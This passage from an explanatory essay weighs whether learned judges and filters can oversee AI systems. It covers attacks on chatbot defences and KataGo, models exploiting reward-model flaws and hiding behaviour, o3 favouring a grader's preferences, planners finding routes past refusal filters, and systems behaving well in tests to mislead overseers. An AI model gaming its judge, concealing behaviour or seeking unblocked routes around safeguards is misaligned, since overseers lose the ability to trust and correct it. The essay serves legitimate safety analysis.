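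The evidence therefore favours Carlsmith's position for frequent, repairable mistakes. It says much less about rare disasters, which the available tests can't reliably measure.

### When an attacker is searching

A low failure rate offers little reassurance when a model faces an attacker, as the attacks on chatbot defences and KataGo showed. A comparison with everyday image classification does not help, because attackers deliberately choose unusual inputs.

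The effort needed to find a failure still matters. If a service can do only limited harm, it may be enough that most attackers would give up before they found one.

Researchers at FAR.AI say that if nobody ever solves the problem, even a well-intentioned system could be tricked into acting against its users, and governments would have strong reasons to trick it. They also draw a more hopeful comparison with cryptography, where codebreakers kept up with cipher designers for decades. An American standard from 1975 was broken in 1999, but its replacement, adopted in 2001, had withstood more than 20 years of scrutiny when they wrote. Defenders of learned models might eventually pull ahead in the same way, though those protecting image classifiers and chatbots haven't yet.

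### When training is searching

Many plans for making advanced AI safe depend on helper models that score the main system's answers or check it for hidden flaws. The FAR.AI researchers argue that if a search can find errors in a helper, the main system will learn to exploit them whenever training rewards this. They roughly rate the risk as high when a system trains against a reward model and lower when it imitates human examples, because fooling a helper then brings little reward. However, they expect imitation to reach only about human ability.

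The system that searches for a failure doesn't need to be sophisticated. In FAR.AI's experiments, an opponent that began with random play was winning decisively against the original KataGo after 0.3% of KataGo's training time. Once KataGo had a defence, this took 6%.

Critics reply that a judge only has to be right about the outputs the main system currently produces, not every possible output. Developers can collect new human ratings of those outputs, retrain the judge, and limit how much the main system changes between rounds. On this view, a fragile judge mostly means developers need more human ratings, and larger models have tended to need fewer.

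This works because training makes a failure frequent enough to find in random checks before it dominates the output. In the earlier example, an overrated bad answer starts at 1 in 10,000 and its odds double with each round. If people check 1,000 random answers at the start and another 1,000 after each round, there is a 95% chance that they will have seen the bad answer by the fourth round's check, when it still makes up only 0.16% of the output. It would need ten more rounds to become the majority.

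The FAR.AI researchers accept that fresh feedback helps, but question how many corrections a judge would need. A modest number may be enough if it learns a general lesson from each one, but the number could be enormous if it needs a separate correction for every kind of error. Other experiments give some support to each possibility. Zhao and colleagues' repaired judge learned to reject empty answers that weren't in its training data, whereas KataGo learned to handle each ring attack it trained on but didn't learn the general lesson.

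Rewarding bad behaviour even briefly could be a problem, because later corrections might teach a system to hide the behaviour instead of dropping it. One suggestion is to run each round of training twice. Developers train the main system, collect human ratings of the result, and use them to improve the judge that assigns rewards. They then return the main system to its earlier state and repeat the round with the better judge. This would be slower, but the final system would never have been rewarded for the failures that the first run exposed.

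The critics expect most failures of this kind to make a product worse rather than dangerous, which gives companies a commercial reason to fix them. The chatbot that began answering questions with the word "Solution" fits this view, since anyone reading its answers would have noticed. Another case fits it less well. Højmark and colleagues found that, on some tests, later versions of o3 followed the grader's preferences more than the company's. Such a model might look fine in every output that people check.

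If the judge stays fixed and optimisation continues, the evidence clearly favours the FAR.AI researchers, because true quality eventually falls while the judge's score keeps rising. If people supply fresh ratings and drift is limited, the critics have the better case about failures that people can recognise. The success of commercial chatbots trained on human feedback is some evidence for their view, but it doesn't show that the method will work on tasks people can't check.

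### When a capable planner is searching

A planner compares possible actions and chooses the one that best serves its goal. If a learned model scores the actions, a more powerful planner examines more of them and is more likely to find a bad one that the model rates highly. Davis warns against using a learned model this way. A model that recognises good actions almost every time on natural inputs isn't safe for guiding an enormous search through unnatural ones.

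Carlsmith largely accepts this and concedes that a system pursuing slightly wrong long-term values with extreme force would create a nearly worthless world. Carlsmith argues that developers should instead build systems that follow instructions and refuse to do certain things, such as resist shutdown. Refusing an action is more like recognising a cat than like creating the most cat-like picture possible, so it should tolerate more error.

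Carlsmith illustrates this with an AI that values "schmonesty", a concept slightly different from human honesty. The AI might still refuse to lie in any situation it actually meets. Two honest people can also disagree about strange hypothetical cases and still both be trustworthy in daily life.

But a planner can also search for ways past a refusal. Suppose a planner compares 100,000 ways to make money, and 1,000 of them are illegal but would each earn more than any legal plan. A filter accepts every legal plan and independently catches each illegal one 99.9% of the time. On average, the filter will be right about 99.999% of the plans, but there is a 63% chance that it accepts at least one illegal plan. If it does, the planner will choose an illegal plan.

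Carlsmith calls this problem "nearest unblocked neighbor". When one harmful route is closed, the planner takes the closest one still open. Carlsmith proposes restricting what the system can do as part of the solution. If only 10 illegal plans were available in the example, the chance that one got through would be about 1%. Carlsmith thinks such restrictions could work for moderately capable systems, which might then help researchers make stronger ones safe.

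KataGo offers some evidence for both sides. It is a planner that uses a neural network as a learned judge of the positions it considers. Looking further ahead generally makes it play better, so searching with an imperfect judge can work extremely well. But KataGo trained on positions from its own games, with the true winner as feedback, and it still misjudged the large rings. Most real plans lack such clear feedback. In planners that work like image generators, giving the judge more influence produces plans that score higher but are less realistic.

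Carlsmith was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. They argue that a superintelligent system would constantly face situations unlike its training because it would have so many more options. Carlsmith replies that developers might be able to increase a system's intelligence while it has no dangerous options, then train and test it at that level before giving it more freedom. Carlsmith also accepts that the comparison with image classifiers no longer holds if a system behaves well in tests in order to mislead people, since no image classifier does that.

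The experiments with images, chatbots and Go can't settle this part of the dispute, because none of them tested a planner that was more capable than its overseers and able to do irreversible harm. But they are a reason to distrust any plan that relies on one fixed judge to stop such a planner. Even Carlsmith, who is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares, calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange, poorly understood motives in AI systems smarter than people, and wants researchers to find an alternative.

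### When people are wrong too

All of these positions treat human judgement as the standard, but people make mistakes and others can manipulate them. The FAR.AI researchers mention cult members who have given up their possessions, their freedom and sometimes their lives. They also mention human raters who were fooled during training by a system that only appeared to grasp an object.

If a person and a learned judge both approve of the same bad plan, they agree, so the plan isn't in the error set $E$. A higher agreement score, a more robust judge or more frequent human ratings would not reveal that the plan is bad. This is also a weakness in the argument from faces. People can check a picture of a face by looking at it, but they can't always tell whether a plan is good from how its results appear. For example, a room can look as though the diamond is still there after somebody has replaced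 it with a fake.

It is much harder to search for failures in people than in models, however, partly because nobody can calculate a gradient through a human brain. The automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers also made 660,000 queries. A person who answered one every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need about 230 days to finish, and would surely notice something odd.

Someone searching for errors in human judgement may not need to experiment on people directly. Gaziv and colleagues searched robust networks for image changes that caused errors, and the same changes misled human viewers. A learned judge that resembles people more closely may therefore be a better guide to what they want, but it may also make it easier to find what fools them.
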